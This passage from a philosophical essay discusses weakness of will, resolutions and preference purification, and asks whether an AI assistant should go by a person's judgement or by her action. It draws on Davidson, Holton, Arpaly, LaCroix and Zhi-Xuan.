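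Many people who make systematic mistakes have not reached a verdict like Anna's, so economists have tried to reconstruct the preferences these people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach "preference purification". It treats departures from conventional rational choice as errors, and they object that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside an outer layer of psychology.

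The man who set a higher price on the big-prize bet but chose the safer one illustrates the problem. To purify his preferences, an economist has to say which bet he would prefer if he reasoned without error. But the psychological explanation is that he uses one process to set prices and another to choose. The explanation includes no third process that would have given the right answer if these two hadn't interfered. He may have no settled preference between the bets for an economist to recover.

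*On the Econ within*, a reply by Infante and colleagues to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends that approach more directly, and distinguishes procedural rationality (broadly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (broadly, having attitudes that fit together). If purified preferences are the ones that would make a person's attitudes fit together, we don't have to suppose that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside that person. Similarly, a spelling checker can identify the correct version of a sentence whether or not the writer had it in mind.

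This is a good answer to the charge that purification requires an inner agent. But there is often more than one way to make someone's attitudes consistent, and the requirement to be consistent doesn't determine which to choose. The man could lower his price for the big-prize bet or change his choice. Anna could put down her glass or decide that a second drink is best after all.

The objection is weaker when the person is akratic. Anna herself judged that she should stop, with the same mind that later moved her to accept the drink, so no economist had to reconstruct her judgement. The observer can therefore go by it without supposing that there is an ideal Anna inside the real one. But he needs another argument if he thinks she should have judged differently.

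### When the judgement is the mistake

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. He believes he ought to turn Jim in, but when he has the chance he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974, and McIntyre later used it to question whether akratic acts are always irrational. Huck's judgement rests mainly on the property rights of Miss Watson, who claims to own Jim. Because it leaves out his affection for Jim and much else that matters, his "better judgement" isn't based on everything he cares about.

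Nomy Arpaly made a similar argument in 2000 with an invented student called Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. Whenever Emily reconsiders this, she discounts how restless, sad and unmotivated she is increasingly becoming, and concludes that she should continue. In fact her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and the people who thrive in her programme are very different from her. One day, acting only on her feelings, she quits. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally without knowing it. In her view, "an agent's best judgment is just another belief", and although leaving conflicts with Emily's belief that she should stay, it fits many more of her other beliefs and desires.

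Defenders of the traditional view can reply that Emily still reasons badly, even though she was lucky in what she did, because she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. This seems right about her reasoning, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what she values, because a person's action can reveal more about her than her careful judgement does, even when the action involves a procedural mistake.

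Arpaly's argument is about rationality, but it suggests that we can find out what people value by comparing both the judgement and the action with the rest of their attitudes. Davidson would have some sympathy with this, since he also thought that we identify attitudes by how they fit with a person's other attitudes. Emily's leaving fits her other attitudes better than her plan to stay does. Huck's loyalty to Jim fits his better than his respect for Miss Watson's property does, because his friendship with Jim influences much of what he does.

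It gives a different result for Anna. Emily left her unhappiness out of her judgement, and Huck left out his friendship, but Anna took account of the wine and the host. The second drink would be better evidence of what she values if she had left something out too. Suppose she has been lonely since moving to the city, has turned down every chance to stay late with friends, and gets up early for a job she no longer likes. She considers none of this when she decides to stop at one drink. Staying for another might then fit her life better than her judgement does, though she may value the company and not the wine.

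Our own values can also influence this kind of comparison. Most readers think that Huck's action shows who he really is, and most also think that slavery is wrong. Suppose another boy judges that he should protect a runaway but turns him in because he craves his neighbours' approval, as he always has. This action may fit the boy's other attitudes as well as Huck's fits his. But many people would be less willing to say that it shows what the boy truly values, and more willing to call it weakness.

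Davidson gives an interpreter some room to favour Huck's decency. He argues in *Problems of Rationality* that an interpreter must match the other person's values to his own closely enough for their differences to make sense, but that this doesn't mean assuming they agree. If an observer always took whichever he liked better, the action or the judgement, as showing the person's real values, his conclusions would reflect his own values more than the person's.

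### Going by what she resolved

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had misunderstood weakness of will. He thinks that ordinary people use the phrase for giving up an intention too easily, whatever the person now judges best. Suppose someone intends on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday. If she breaks her leg before the run, nobody will call her weak. But if she formed the intention because she expected to feel lazy on Tuesday, and then stays at home because she feels lazy, people may well call her weak.

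Holton calls intentions of this kind *resolutions*. People form them to protect themselves against inclinations they expect to have later. To see how this differs from akrasia, suppose that some versions of Anna resolve on the way to dinner to have only one drink, whatever the host says:

| | Still judges, as she accepts, that stopping is best | Now judges that a second drink is best |
|---|---|---|
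| **Had resolved to have one** | Akratic, and weak in Holton's sense | Weak in Holton's sense, but not akratic |
| **Had made no resolution** | Akratic only | Simply changed her mind |

The table assumes that she had no good reason to give up her resolution. Holton accepts that this can't be purely descriptive, because we have to ask whether it was reasonable to reconsider. If a friend arrived with terrible news and asked her to stay for another drink, she might be right to give up the resolution.

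Holton was explaining weakness of will, not how to discover someone's values, but if he is right about resolutions, they look like good evidence of those values. Anna expected the host to offer her more wine, expected to want it, and decided in advance not to let that desire determine what she did. She had therefore already taken her later desire for the wine into account. Resolutions can also leave visible evidence. Anna might book a taxi for ten o'clock or tell a friend that she is only having one glass.

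Resolutions are most useful when a person's judgement changes under pressure. McIntyre pointed out in 2006 that the traditional view of akrasia gives someone who is about to break a resolution a perverse incentive to persuade herself that breaking it is best, because she then escapes the charge of acting against her judgement. McIntyre thinks it is usually more rational to give in and admit it. A machine that went only by Anna's latest judgement would be misled in the same way. It would conclude that she values a second glass of wine more than stopping if she talked herself into it, and that she doesn't if she stayed honest with herself, although she broke the same resolution in both cases.

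But people also make foolish resolutions. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, he fails to do what he set out to do. McIntyre agrees that this is a fault, but thinks it would be much worse to keep such a resolution whatever the cost. His drinking is surely better evidence of what he values than his resolution was. So a resolution shows what someone cared about when they made it, and an observer has to ask whether they had good reason to give it up.

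Addiction makes choices look like especially unreliable evidence of what a person values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nick Heather argues that addicts consistently act against both their present judgements and their earlier resolutions. Henden denies that addiction is a form of weakness of will. He points out that cues an addict isn't aware of can trigger a relapse, and that addicts may keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy. Many also make an effort to stop that would be enough for most people in most situations. If so, an observer can learn more about what these people value from how hard they try to stop than from whether they succeed.

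### What asking Anna would add

When a person's judgement and action conflict, an obvious way to find out what she values is to ask her. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that, except in simple cases, a machine must be able to communicate with people in language to reliably share their values.

LaCroix's main argument starts from what economists call a principal–agent problem, where one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. He thinks missing information is a more fundamental cause of failure than conflicting goals. Suppose a principal picks a number, and both parties win a prize if the agent guesses it. They want the same thing, but the agent will probably fail because it doesn't know the number. Conversely, in a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract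 that makes the agent do what the principal wants, even if their goals conflict. LaCroix concludes that people and machines need a way to share information, and that sharing complex values requires something as flexible as language.

He also compares asking people what they want with inferring it from their behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The same behaviour can fit many reward functions. Observation is also slow, and when the stakes are high a machine may have to act before it has observed enough.

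The contract argument depends on an idealised model, as LaCroix acknowledges, and even complete information wouldn't help a principal who couldn't enforce the contract. He also offers a weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, and this is much easier to accept. A short conversation with Anna could tell an observer things that would be hard to learn by watching her:

- **What she believes.** She can say whether she thinks the bottle is alcohol-free.
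- **What she judges, and why.** Her concern might be her early start, her health or a promise to her sister.
- **What she would want in other circumstances.** He can ask whether she would have a second drink if somebody cancelled her meeting. Words can describe situations that she may never face.
- **How she would like other people to respond.** She might welcome a reminder but object to a secret message to the host.

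Davidson agreed that speech matters, and wrote that we generally find out exactly what someone wants or believes only by interpreting what she says. But he emphasised the need to interpret, since a sentence's meaning doesn't settle what the speaker is using it to do. In his example, someone says "This pig is fat" in order to sell the pig. People can also express their values without evaluative words, as when two friends choosing a car show their approval by mentioning its steering. And someone who commends an act may not think it desirable.

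If Anna tells the host "I really should stop", she may be reporting her judgement, accepting politely, or inviting him to insist. If she says "It's getting late", she may be expressing the same judgement without mentioning what she should do. The observer has to choose between these readings using what else he knows about her, including how she behaves. He therefore cannot treat what she says as independent evidence for checking all his other interpretations.

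A listener can often still be fairly sure what a speaker means. The harder problem is that even a clear, sincere answer may not resolve the conflict between judgement and action. In Bratman's example, Sam tells his friend that it would be best to abstain and that he is drinking anyway. The friend now knows both Sam's judgement and his choice, so misunderstanding or missing information can't explain the difference. LaCroix accepts that language isn't sufficient for aligning values, and Sam's case illustrates one reason why.

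Perhaps the friend should ask Sam, "When you judge one thing and do another, which should I go by?" His answer would be useful, but it would be another judgement, and relying on it means already trusting his judgement over his behaviour, even if he answers "Go by what I do". He might also answer differently tomorrow morning, when he is sober. Asking people how to interpret them is sensible and respectful, but it can't independently prove that their judgements deserve priority.

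### Something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences. They use "preferentist" for a group of views which hold, among other things, that preferences adequately represent what people value and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one or more people. They present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, and don't claim to have a decisive argument.

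One of their criticisms is that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often for the occasion, so preferences aren't basic and a bare ranking leaves those reasons out. Suppose the machine records only that Anna prefers one drink to two. It can't determine from this whether to advise her differently on a Saturday, but recording that she is worried about getting up would let it do so.

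Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people may have values that they can't put on a single scale. A driver may be happy to accept a longer drive for better scenery, but someone may not know how to weigh an evening with friends against being good at her job. They therefore think that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. For other cases, they suggest models that can leave some options unranked. Such a model would suit a guest who never manages to decide between the wine and the morning, but it describes Anna less naturally, because she compared them and reached a verdict.

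Their alternative is to design AI systems around norms that suit their roles, just as we expect different things of a doctor and a shop assistant. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on what that means. Anna's preferences would still matter to her assistant, but satisfying them would no longer be its only aim.

This could make the decision at dinner easier. A reasonable norm might require the assistant to remind Anna of things she has asked it to remember, to avoid deceiving her, and to let her make lawful choices about her own body. The assistant would then mention her early start once, let her decide about the second drink, and not secretly message the host. People could agree on this even if they disagreed about whether her judgement or her action shows what she values.

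The disagreement returns when people write a norm for which of Anna's wishes the assistant should respect. Suppose she told it last week, "Don't let me order a second drink, even if I ask", and tonight she tells it to order one. A norm that an assistant should follow its user's instructions doesn't help, because her two instructions conflict. The people who write the norm must decide whether her resolution or her present choice has more authority, and they may disagree for the same reasons other people do.
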